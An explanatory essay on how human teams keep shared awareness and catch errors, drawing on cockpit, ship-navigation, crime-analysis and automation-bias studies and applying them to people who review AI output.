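An airliner's wings are designed for high speeds. To fly slowly without stalling, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps in stages, and each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keeps track of these speeds. One pilot flies, while the other monitors the instruments, talks to air traffic control and runs the checklists.

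1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the monitoring pilot reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds.
2. She opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps fully extended.
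3. She slides four pointers, called speed bugs, around the edge of her airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128, and reads the values aloud.
4. The flying pilot repeats the values and sets the bugs on his own dial.
5. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, he calls for the next flap setting. She checks that the speed is right for it and moves the lever.
6. On the final approach, each pilot compares the bugs on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they match. At 500 feet she calls out the height, how far the speed is from its target, and the rate of descent.

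Once the speed bugs (movable markers on the airspeed dial) are in place, both pilots can see whether the needle is close to a marker instead of recalling a speed and comparing it with the dial. Hutchins argues that this makes the task easier without improving anyone's memory.

The repeated copies also expose slips. If the flying pilot mishears 177 as 172, his colleague can hear the mistake in the readback, and later the two dials will differ. A wrong card is harder to catch, because both dials will match it. The pilots can catch it by comparing the weight printed on the card with the weight on the fuel panel a few inches above, but the final checklist item does not require them to. If the panel itself showed the wrong weight, everything in the cockpit would match.

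Hutchins based his account on an airline's manual and more than 100 flights he observed. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, so he can explain how the checks work but not how often they catch a mistake. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his account does not fully describe how crew and machine work as one system.

Airlines teach a general version of the read-back, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues call "Verbalize Verify Monitor" in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. A pilot states an intended action, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. Crews also learn to expect errors from everyone, so that pointing one out carries less stigma. Shively and colleagues want to extend this training to automated teammates. For an AI agent, that would mean announcing a step before taking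 it, so that a person can object.

### Three lines on a chart

On a large ship entering harbour, navigation is too much work for one person. Observers sight landmarks and report each one's direction as a three-digit bearing, and a plotter draws the bearings as lines on a chart. Two lines would fix the ship's position, but the team always takes three. Because no measurement is perfect, the lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a bad bearing makes the triangle visibly larger. For a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of three degrees moves the line by about 190 metres. The plotter can therefore see that something is wrong without having to suspect anyone, but may not be able to tell which bearing is wrong.

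In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed and recorded such teams at work aboard several ships. They were surprised by how many errors the teams made, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. They give no counts, so this is their judgement from close observation rather than a measured rate.

They conclude that to catch an error, someone must be able to see or hear the faulty work, know enough to recognise that it is wrong, be paying attention at the time, and have a perspective that makes the error noticeable. An observer may treat a bearing as three digits on a scale, while the plotter has to think of it as a direction and so is more likely to notice that it is implausible. In the dam example, a shared screen lets all three reviewers see the flow table, but it doesn't give the planner a hydrologist's knowledge or make anyone think of the figures as water going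 over a spillway.

On ships, novice navigators start by taking bearings and later move up to plotting, so the people who receive the data have usually done the job that produced it. People who review AI output often lack this experience, even when they know the subject well.

Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who takes no part in the calculations and only watches for errors. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator may notice an error later than someone doing the work would have. People who can see and hear all their colleagues' work are also more easily distracted. Seifert and Hutchins hesitate over telling bearing-takers what reading would be plausible, because it would help them notice their own mistakes but might also influence what they read off the scale. An AI's answer could affect a reviewer in the same way.

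### Where a team's awareness is

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. The hydrologist would see the flow figures, realise that they are too small for the river, and foresee that the spillway will overflow far more often than the analysis predicts.

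Endsley thinks team members need the same information only where their roles overlap. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, quote her definition of shared situation awareness (SA) as the degree to which members have the same awareness "on shared SA requirements". A team can apply this by listing what each role has to know, finding the overlaps, and making sure that people have the same information there. For example, the hydrologist and the engineer both need the size of the largest expected flood, but only the engineer needs the strength of the concrete. A display that shows everything to everyone may make the shared items harder to find.

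Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues treat situation awareness as a property of the whole system of people and tools. They argue that team members can understand the same event differently, as long as their understandings are compatible. For example, a hydrologist may read a flow figure as a sign of a river in flood, while an engineer reads it as a load on a gate. This implies that teams should get each piece of information to whoever needs it, in a form that suits their job, and make clear who or what holds the rest. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) extends the idea of compatible awareness to teams that include AI agents.

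Nancy Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition treats a team's thinking as something the team does. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* explains that Cooke looks for this thinking in communication and coordination rather than in how much the members' knowledge overlaps. For example, two reviewers who each know half of the hidden profile from the previous section have not solved it until one tells the other. On this view, a manager should have the team practise passing on surprises and should study who tells whom what, and how soon.

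The MD-80 cockpit illustrates the disagreement. If a researcher covered the dials and neither pilot could recall the speed of 152 knots, a test of the pilots' knowledge would record a gap. Stanton and Salmon would reply that the speed card and the speed bugs (markers on the airspeed dial) hold the number where the pilots can use it, and Cooke would ask whether the callouts came on time. One objection to attributing awareness to tools is that a speed bug understands nothing, so a person must still grasp what it means when the needle drops below it. The objection matters for AI oversight because a warning stored in a log is useless until someone reads it.

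### Freezing the screen and planting a fault

The most common objective test of situation awareness is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter pauses a simulation, blanks the screens and asks each participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The answers can then be compared with the true state of the simulation. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) contrasts this with a popular self-rating scale, SART, which has ten questions and the formula

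awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

People who feel they understand the situation and have attention to spare score high on SART even if they are wrong. In 2009 Salmon and colleagues compared freeze questions, self-ratings and interviews on a military planning task. Only the answers to the freeze questions correlated significantly with performance, and the three measures did not correlate significantly with one another.

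A researcher can also count how often team members give the same answer, but agreement and accuracy need separate scores. Three dam reviewers who all wrongly answer that the spillway will fill once in ten thousand years would still get a perfect score for agreement.

Cooke's group tests communication instead, in a simulator where three people fly a drone to photograph targets. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes 40-minute missions with a pilot, a photographer and a navigator. In a method called CAST (coordinated awareness of situation by teams), the experimenter introduces an unexpected problem, or "roadblock", such as a broken radio link, and records who notices it, who tells whom and whether the team gets around it. A team can do well even if no single member understands the whole situation.

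*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, reports that teams with an autonomous member score significantly lower on CAST than all-human teams. It attributes the difference to software that fails to anticipate its teammates' needs, especially when something unexpected happens. But poorer coordination does not always reduce overall performance. In 2018 Nathan McNeese, Cooke and colleagues compared 30 drone teams, ten with a software pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot and ten with an experienced experimenter as pilot. The teams with a software pilot did as well over whole missions as those with an inexperienced human pilot, although they handled individual targets less efficiently. Their task was to take photographs with the software's help, and they were not asked to find errors in its work.

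### Teams that supervise AI agents

Organisations that use AI agents rely heavily on people to check them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. Research on "human-AI teams" has grown, but the term covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sort 53 papers into five types of team and doubt that findings carry over between types. Their examples include a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building, and two people and an AI flying a photographic mission.

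In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied established teams at a large technology company. The company put an AI agent into the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the study but took no part in the interviews.

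The agent had access to the same files as its human colleagues but misread many of them. It treated old notes and speculative drafts as current fact. It also mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions, and one morning developers arrived to find many comments about errors that did not exist. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The teams used emoji to show that somebody had seen a message or dealt with it, so when the agent added its own, people had to work out whether they meant anything. People can take such an emoji, like the engineer's "flows fine", as a sign that a check has taken place.

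People and the agent also did not see the same things. The developers had deliberately prevented the agent from using its private conversations in the group chat, and some staff moved sensitive discussions to channels it could not read. It was unclear who was in charge of the agent, and one user compared it to an intern with nine people giving instructions. These problems fit Stanton and Salmon's account well, because the agent had the information but lacked an understanding of it compatible with its colleagues'. The interviews cannot show how many of the agent's real errors the teams caught.

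Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) measured results in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, but only with simulated people. They gave an AI agent 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology and added one or two simulated collaborators, played by the same language model with different instructions. One specialised in data and the other in research questions. All could use the shared chat, but each simulated person could see only their own past actions, while the agent could see everybody's.

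| Team | Score without added structure | Score with added structure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The full team sent more messages than the pairs and did worse. In one session, a collaborator suggested a criterion for dates, the agent misapplied it, and nobody checked the edit. With added structure, the team wrote down before starting who knew what and what evidence the answer would need, then chose certain actions that a named member had to approve. This raised the full team's score by 0.13, but its lead over the agent alone was only 0.05, about the standard error of the agent's score. Since one model played every role, the collaborators probably shared many blind spots, and real specialists might contribute more. The result does support naming an approver for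 particular steps, which a shared chat alone does not do.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked alone on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and others misread the evidence they had. A teammate who ran a different test might have helped in any of these cases, but one who only saw that a colleague was satisfied would not have.

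None of these studies measured both a team's awareness and the number of AI errors it caught. The drone and workspace experiments link coordination to how well teams complete a task, but we can only guess that the same habits help them notice a fluent but wrong answer.

### Seventeen miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with more than 1,000 passengers. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, so it does not account for drift. The receiver beeped for less than a second and showed two small codes between the latitude and longitude. Nobody noticed, and for the next 34 hours wind and current pushed the ship sideways.

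Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, explain why the officers' checks failed. The autopilot calculated its own position as a backup and would have sounded an alarm if that position had differed from the receiver's. But it regularly corrected its estimate with data from the same receiver, so the two always matched. Every hour the officers compared the radar map with the paper chart, and both of those used the receiver's position too. Several officers said they had looked at the figures on a separate radio-navigation set near the receiver, but they never plotted them on the chart, where the difference would have been obvious.

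On the second evening, the chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, saw a radar echo exactly where the map showed one, and took it as confirmation of the ship's position. The echo came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, which he could not identify by eye because of glare from the sun. He handed over to the second officer at eight o'clock. When the next buoy failed to appear, the second officer assumed that the radar had missed it and told the captain that it had been sighted. Lookouts reported lights, and later blue and white water, but the second officer did not act. At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be.

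American accident investigators listed the chances the officers had missed. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that the officers were doing what seemed reasonable with the displays they had, and that blaming their diligence leaves the faulty design in place. Either way, the team had a shared picture. If someone had paused work on the bridge that evening and asked for the ship's position, the officers would probably have confidently given the same wrong answer.

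Navigators at sea can check their position against a coastline. Reviewers can check some AI output in a similar way, by running code, looking up a legal rule or opening the gauge records. But for a forecast, or a judgement about which risks matter most, there may be nothing to look up when the team has to decide, and further checks may depend on the same source as the output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, examining silent failures in a working AI agent system with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. These kept passing through most of the incidents, though the collection favours failures that tests had missed. The best detector was a person who looked at the product as a user would. The maintainers also had an AI model review each day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but a bug in its own sampling led it to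 report a complete text as truncated.

Before a team treats agreement as confirmation, its members can ask each other where they got the answer. If the hydrologist, the engineer and the planner all took the flood figure from the AI's table, they are relying on a single source.

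## Experiments with shared visual workspaces

A shared screen can help team members combine evidence they hold separately, but it can also lead them all to the same wrong conclusion. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell universities have studied both effects using a fictional murder investigation. Their interest in police work stems from two real investigations.

In one case, the Vancouver police suspected that a serial killer was behind a group of cases but did not tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who were working with them. *Effects of Implicit Sharing in Collaborative Analysis* (Goyal, Leshed and colleagues, 2014) suggests that such gaps in communication may have delayed the investigation and led to more victims. A court convicted Robert Pickton of six murders in 2007. In the other case, American police charged Demetrius Smith with murder in 2008 and ignored a second man who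 had a motive and an opportunity, according to *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis* (Goyal and Fussell, 2016). Smith served five years in prison before he was exonerated.

The Vancouver police shared too little information, while the investigators in the Smith case settled on one suspect too early. A workspace that helps investigators share more may also make them more likely to settle on a suspect too early, because it passes on colleagues' hunches as quickly as their evidence.

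### The serial-killer task

Most of the experiments use the same task with small changes. In the 2014 version, two students play detectives on one team. They sit in separate cubicles, wear noise-cancelling headphones and communicate only through the computer. Their files cover six old, unsolved murders and one new one. The same person committed four of the old murders, and the students have an hour to work out who it was.

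The files contain 20 documents, which mention about 40 suspects and witnesses. Each student can open 13 documents, six of which the partner can also open. Twelve clues connect the murders and point to the killer. Each student has four clues that the partner lacks, and both have the other four, so the task is a hidden profile. The clue that gives the killer's name is in a witness report on the new murder, which the killer did not commit, so a pair that sets the new case aside as irrelevant cannot solve the old ones. At the end, each student separately names the killer and writes down the clues.

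The experimenters wrote the case, so they know the right answer. But the students know that there is a killer to find, whereas people who review an AI's analysis don't know whether it contains an error. Reviewers can also go wrong by rejecting sound work, which the task can't measure. The task most resembles the stage of the dam review after somebody has noticed that the floods look small, when the team has to decide whether the cause is a dry catchment, another dam upstream or a wrong unit. The results are a poor guide to whether a team would notice the small floods.

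### Diagrams of both partners' evidence

Balakrishnan, Fussell and Kiesler (2008), in *Do visualizations improve synchronous remote collaboration?*, gave each pair one of four tools. Some pairs had only a spreadsheet. Others had network diagrams, which show connections in the evidence as lines, but each partner could see only their own. A third group of pairs could view shared diagrams but not work with them, and a fourth had full use of one shared diagram that covered all the evidence.

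All three kinds of diagram produced better results than the spreadsheet. Pairs with full use of the shared diagram did best, and having it led them to use the tool and discuss the case more. View-only sharing held pairs back somewhat, and their success depended even more on how well they communicated. One possible reason is that a person who spots something in a view-only diagram has to ask the partner to follow it up.

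*Scaling Collaboration over Data and People*, a research proposal from about 2009 by Kiesler, Fussell and two colleagues, reports that a diagram merging the partners' evidence raised the share of pairs who solved the case from 25% to 67%. The diagram could have helped pairs connect evidence such as the bus timetables in the files. If one partner's documents put a victim on a certain route and the other partner's documents put a second victim on it, neither partner can see the link alone, but a merged diagram has a line from each victim to that route.

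The proposal also reports that two people working together did no better than one person who had the same evidence and comparable tools. In many cases they did worse, and they took longer to reach a conclusion. Diagrams helped both pairs and people who worked alone, so some of the benefit came from having a diagram rather than from sharing it.

One person's performance is a low standard for a pair, and two analysts working separately would probably have set a higher one. If those two gave different names, however, somebody would still have to choose one. Reviewers of AI output can pool their work more easily, because they can report every error that either of them found and check each one.

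### When both partners have everything

In their next experiment, reported in *Pitfalls of information access with visualizations in remote collaborative analysis*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2010) gave each partner either half of the evidence or all of it. Within each arrangement, pairs had a spreadsheet, private diagrams or a shared diagram.

Diagrams again improved the analysis overall, but the improvement depended on how the evidence was divided. When both partners had diagrams and all the evidence, their discussion declined, they considered fewer hypotheses, and they persisted with the wrong one. These pairs showed more confirmation bias than pairs in which each partner had half the evidence.

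People who each hold half of a case have to ask each other questions, which may bring out new explanations of the case. Two people who have both seen everything may feel there is nothing left to ask. But they also had twice as much to read, so they may have had less time and attention for discussion. The experiment does not distinguish between these two possibilities, and the remedies differ. A longer deadline would help an overloaded pair but would not give two people with identical files a reason to talk.

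Organisations usually give every reviewer the whole AI output, the arrangement that narrowed the search here, but dividing the output among reviewers also causes problems. In the research proposal, Kiesler and colleagues imagine a team of detectives who are each working on one murder that took place near a hospital. None of them can see that the hospitals form a pattern, because it appears only when the cases are compared. Detectives may also keep a tentative idea to themselves for fear of blame if it wastes everybody's time. Reviewers who had each read one chapter of an AI's analysis would find it just as hard to spot a contradiction between two chapters.

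Together, the 2008 and 2010 results favour a compromise in which each reviewer takes a different part of the source material and a shared diagram connects their findings. Nobody has to read everything, but links between two people's parts can still appear in the diagram. The experiments tested this with pairs, and a diagram that joins the findings of six reviewers may be too crowded to read.

### Notes that appear on both screens

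Agencies are often not allowed to show each other their files, so partners cannot always share a diagram of the raw evidence. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether partners could share notes instead. They built a workspace called SAVANT, which gave each student two monitors. The left one showed the documents, a map, a timeline and a network diagram. Each annotation a student made there appeared on the right monitor as a digital sticky note, which the student could move, pile up or connect to other notes.

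The experiment had 34 pairs of students. In half of them, each student's notes also appeared automatically on the partner's monitor, almost at once. In the other half, notes stayed private. All pairs could use a chat box.

Students with automatic sharing listed 3.5 correct clues on average, compared with 2.1 for those with private notes. They also rated the notes much more useful, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 2.9. But they were no better at solving the case. The killer's name appeared in the reports of 62% of students with shared notes and 74% of those with private notes. With only 17 pairs in each group, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, so it is not evidence that sharing did harm. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

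The clue lists may help explain why more clues did not lead to more solutions. Pairs with shared notes listed 4.7 different clues between them, including 2.2 that both partners listed. Pairs with private notes listed 3.1, with 1.1 in common. A partner's list therefore added about 1.2 new clues to a student's own with sharing and 1.0 without. Automatic sharing helped students remember more clues, but many of the additional ones were also on their partner's list. Goyal and colleagues think the pairs spent much of their effort on clues they had already found instead of looking for gaps.

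They mention groupthink as a risk here, but partners can end up remembering the same things without any wish to agree, because a note on the screen reminds both of them of the same clue. In an organisation, a busy board of shared notes can mean that several people know about the same few problems.

Other experiments on sharing have had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues cite a small one in which automatic sharing made answers more accurate, and another, on emergency planning, in which people chose what to share and accuracy did not improve.

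### A display of attention

Goyal and Fussell kept the automatic notes and looked for a way to stop pairs from fixing on one suspect. They gave half of their pairs two more features. The first was a table where students could enter each hypothesis along with evidence for it, evidence against it, and whether they accepted it, rejected it or needed more information. The second was a row of small figures that showed which suspects the pair had been discussing. The row works as follows:

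1. At the start there are four blank figures, as a reminder that the pair has no suspects yet.
2. A student annotates a witness statement that mentions Dennis Rathbone. The software recognises the name in the new note and labels a figure with it.
3. More names follow, each with its own figure. Blank figures stay beside them, to suggest that the pair may have missed somebody.
4. Every time a name appears in a note, a chat message or a hypothesis, its figure becomes darker. The suspect most recently named in a hypothesis turns red.
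5. After a while Rathbone's figure may be almost black while Marilyn Stokes's is still pale. The pair can see that they have hardly talked about her, and can decide whether that is reasonable.

The shading depends on how often a name comes up, regardless of what the students say about it, so even a message that Rathbone has a perfect alibi darkens his figure.

Goyal and Fussell tested 25 pairs of students and excluded five, mostly because of failed internet connections. In the remaining 20 pairs, 75% of students with the new features included the killer's name in their reports, compared with 30% of those without. Students with the features also listed more clues (4.3 compared with 2.9), though this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

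The result is less secure than its size suggests. The significance test for naming the killer gave a *p*-value of 0.004, but it counted the 40 students individually, and partners tend to give the same name. There were only ten pairs in each condition. If eight of the ten pairs with the features had solved the case and three of the ten without them, an exact test on pairs would have given a *p*-value of about 0.07.

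Comparing the two experiments raises another doubt, because the 2016 pairs without the new features had much the same workspace as the 2014 pairs with automatic sharing.

| Experiment | Workspace | Students who named the killer |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, 34 pairs, 60 minutes | Private notes | 74% |
| | Automatically shared notes | 62% |
| Goyal and Fussell, 20 pairs, 50 minutes | Automatically shared notes | 30% |
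| | Automatically shared notes, hypothesis table and attention display | 75% |

With shared notes alone, the rate was 62% in one experiment and 30% in the other. The shorter time limit and chance differences between small groups of students may each explain some of this gap. The best workspace in the 2016 experiment did about as well as private notes had two years earlier. The comparison within the 2016 experiment is still the fairer test, because the experimenters randomly assigned pairs to the two versions. But the pairs without the features may have done unusually badly, which would exaggerate the benefit.

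Goyal and Fussell tested the two features only together, but the students' comments suggest that the display helped more. Several said they used it to check that they were not concentrating on one case or talking too much about one person. Most filled in the hypothesis table only late in the session, to record conclusions they had already reached. They tended to enter supporting evidence and leave the column for contrary evidence empty, especially when they and their partner had already agreed on the hypothesis.

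The display included a figure for everyone whose name came up, even people with no connection to the case a student was working on, and some students stopped looking at it. One student took a dark figure as a sign that he and his partner were right to agree on a suspect, although the display was meant to warn of narrow attention.

Reviewers of a long AI analysis could use a similar display with a figure for each chapter or claim. The flow table in the dam analysis would stay pale until somebody mentioned it, but the engineer's remark "flows fine" would darken it as much as a real check. A more useful version, which nobody in these experiments tried, would change colour only when a reviewer had opened the gauge records and attached what they found.

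### What users thought

In 2016, students who had the new features rated the workspace 2.95 out of 5 for usefulness, while others rated the plain version 3.68. In 2014, students liked automatic sharing, but it did not raise the solution rate. An organisation that chose between these tools by asking its staff would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

Goyal and Fussell suggest that the ratings were low because the extra features demanded more explicit work and divided people's attention, and because students who solved the case may have credited their own ability instead of the tool. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the features do not seem to have exhausted anyone.

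Dislike of a tool still matters outside the laboratory, where people can refuse to use it. Goyal (2017) reports in *Designing Tools for Collaborative Sensemaking During Complex Crime Analysis* that working analysts often avoid specialised software because it is too complex or does not suit the way they think. They prefer web searches, spreadsheets and paper notes that they can spread out on a table. A reviewer with a deadline may likewise close an awkward display that a student would put up with for an agreed 90-minute session.

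### Rating evidence against every explanation

CACHE, the workspace that Pirolli's team built, handles contrary evidence differently from an empty column. It is a shared version of analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that professional analysts use. The analyst rates all the evidence against every explanation, then looks for explanations to reject. The three explanations for the small floods in the dam analysis might produce this table:

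| Evidence | Dry catchment | Dam upstream | Wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's table shows small floods | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rainfall records show frequent heavy storms | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| A gauge just above the reservoir recorded floods about 35 times larger | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

The first row fits every explanation, so it cannot help the team choose. A reviewer who favoured the upstream dam could cite two rows in support, but the third counts against it. Someone who collected only supporting evidence might never have looked for the third. The method cannot help if the right explanation has no column, so a team that never considers a wrong unit as the cause will compare two wrong answers.

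In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) examined how a group's make-up affects bias when its members use this tool. Groups whose members all leaned the same way at the start became more biased, as in Pirolli's figures, so the table evidently did not protect them. Each member could see the others' ratings, which agreed with their own.

The paper suggests that CACHE may reduce both bias and the burden of working together. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every group used CACHE and none used an ordinary chat box and notes for comparison. It does test the choice of members, and the lesson is to find out what people think before putting them together. A manager who discovers that all three reviewers already trust the AI's flood chapter could have them work separately or bring in someone who doubts it.

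Goyal and Fussell report that almost half the participants in another of Convertino's studies wanted more control over how a rigid table displayed information. They also cite earlier research in which a rigid structure improved group decisions even though users saw little value in it.

### Other people's readings of a chart

The detectives in these experiments could discuss what they saw, but on many data websites people see only a summary of what strangers have concluded. In *The Impact of Social Information on Visual Judgments* (2011), Hullman, Adar and Shah asked more than 300 people to judge quantities in charts and showed some of them other people's answers. Participants who saw unbiased answers made fewer errors than those who saw none, while those who saw biased answers made more. The researchers also found evidence of information cascades, in which later viewers repeat an early mistake.

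Adding viewers may not remove such a mistake. Suppose the true value is 40 and the answers on display average 50. Each new viewer reads the chart correctly but then moves halfway towards the display, to 45. Their average will be 45 whether there are ten of them or a thousand. If the website then shows that average to a second round of viewers, their average will be 42.5, and after a few more rounds the error will almost disappear. But the error will last longer if viewers give little weight to their own reading. If each moves nine tenths of the way towards the display, the average will still be about 46 after five rounds.

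Estimating a quantity from a chart takes seconds and needs no expertise, so the experiment isolates social influence well but leaves out discussion and evidence. A larger and messier example is the search for the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013, when Reddit users tried to identify them from public material and publicly accused the wrong person. Goyal recounts that once somebody had accused a person, others looked for evidence that supported the accusation and ignored evidence against it.

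A workspace can show where colleagues have looked without showing what they concluded. Kiesler and her colleagues describe menus and sliders marked with traces of earlier users' activity. In controlled studies, these marks helped analysts direct their attention better, for instance by making neglected parts of the data visible. With such marks, the hydrologist would have seen that the engineer had opened the flood chapter but not the gauge records. That would have given her a reason to look at the records without revealing his judgment that the flows were fine, which she might have copied.

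### Taking over a colleague's analysis

In teams that work in shifts, one person hands over a half-finished analysis, and the next has to decide how much of it to trust. Aimee Kane and her colleagues used detective tasks to study what happens when some of a remote colleague's information is wrong. According to Kane's overview, *Computer Supported Collaboration* (2026), analysts often took inaccurate information as helpful and then did worse than people who had received only the raw data. The researchers call this "teammate inaccuracy blindness". Accurate information from a second colleague could help, provided the analyst noticed that it conflicted with the first colleague's information.

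Telling people to be sceptical had mixed results in *Inaccuracy blindness in collaboration persists, even with an evaluation prompt* (Kane, Kiesler and Kang, 2018). Participants searching for a serial killer were given a prompt that encouraged them to evaluate a collaborator's information. The prompt partly worked in a first experiment, but in a larger one participants were misled despite it. A label such as "AI output may contain mistakes" is a weaker measure than this prompt, so it may also fail, although people may be more suspicious of a machine than of a teammate.

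The comparison with raw data is especially relevant to AI oversight because a reviewer who starts from an AI's summary is like the analyst who receives a colleague's notes. An accurate summary saves time, but a reviewer given a wrong one might have done better with the sources alone. A second, independent account showed some promise as a remedy. A team could give the incoming reviewer two summaries, prepared separately by different people or by AI systems with different sources, and mark the points on which they disagree.

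Researchers have begun to put AI output into these handovers. In *Developing HATIT*, Paletz, Kane and colleagues (2024) interviewed intelligence professionals and built a task in which one analyst takes over from another in a fictional world with 59 documents. Among other things, they asked whether an AI assistant would reduce inaccuracy blindness or make it worse (UMD College of Information, *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks*). In their first experiment, run before ChatGPT's release, some participants had a simple AI that summarised documents and listed the topics of social media posts.

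Participants with the AI had a more accurate idea of who knew what, and they also reported more frustration and time pressure. Knowing who knows what helps a reviewer ask the right colleague about a figure, but it is not the same as catching a wrong figure. The assistant was also much weaker than the systems organisations use now.

The way a team schedules its work may change what it gets from the same AI tool. In *Effects of Collaboration on the Performance of Interactive Theme Discovery Systems*, Chen, Das and colleagues analyse how results differ when researchers work together at the same time and when they work at different times, using three language-processing tools that help them find themes in text. Unlike a murder mystery, this task has no single right answer, so it is closer to reviewing an AI's judgement about which risks matter most, but it is also harder to say which team did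 better.

Summaries also affect what a person can contribute. *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* compared what intelligence analysts remembered from full documents with what they remembered from automatic summaries. The analysts recalled more details from the full texts and more often turned the summaries into broad statements. A reviewer who takes over with only a summary of the flood chapter may therefore miss a detail such as a wrong unit in a table heading. They may remember that the spillway is safe but recall no figure that could make them doubt it when the gauge records arrive.

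## Experiments with two people monitoring one automated system

Control rooms and cockpits often have two people watching the same automated system, for much the same reason that they have backup equipment. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent components both fail only one time in a hundred. But people who share a job know that someone else is also watching, and each may watch less carefully as a result. Psychologists have tested this with simple tasks in which participants have to notice an automated system's occasional mistakes.

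### Pilots and co-pilots

People show automation bias when they rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. This leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, first measures how often people working alone miss events that an automated aid fails to announce. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events but failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still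 helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, then tested whether a second person would help. Of their 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. This time the aid failed to announce six events and also gave six false instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

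On average they made 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six and 3.25 commission errors. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. If a lone student misses 1.85 of six events, two students who miss events independently would both miss only about 0.6. Given how much the scores varied, a gain that large would very probably have shown up with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, but a gain of half an error could easily have gone unnoticed.

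The experiment also put the second person in a fairly weak position. The "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, so a co-pilot who looked up from the arithmetic and noticed it had to get the pilot to act within that time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, finds that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as they did for both members of these crews. Skitka and colleagues did not record where anyone looked, so they could not tell whether co-pilots stopped watching or noticed problems and failed to pass them on.

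The students received one of three kinds of training. The first group, which had the normal training, learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. The second learned that they must check, and the third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group made 3.84 commission errors on average and the third made 2.59, so even the third group followed more than four in ten of the false instructions. The second group made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement on the first. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

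None of the training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a false instruction gives people something to check, whereas an event the automation misses gives them no cue. Reviewers of an AI's risk analysis have the same problem. They can test the claim that the spillway will rarely fill, but if the analysis never mentions landslides into the reservoir, nothing in the text will prompt them to ask about landslides.

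NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, and the crews showed automation bias too. No pilots worked alone in that experiment, so it is evidence that two trained people can make these errors together, but not of how many more a single pilot would have made.

### What a 25% loss costs a pair

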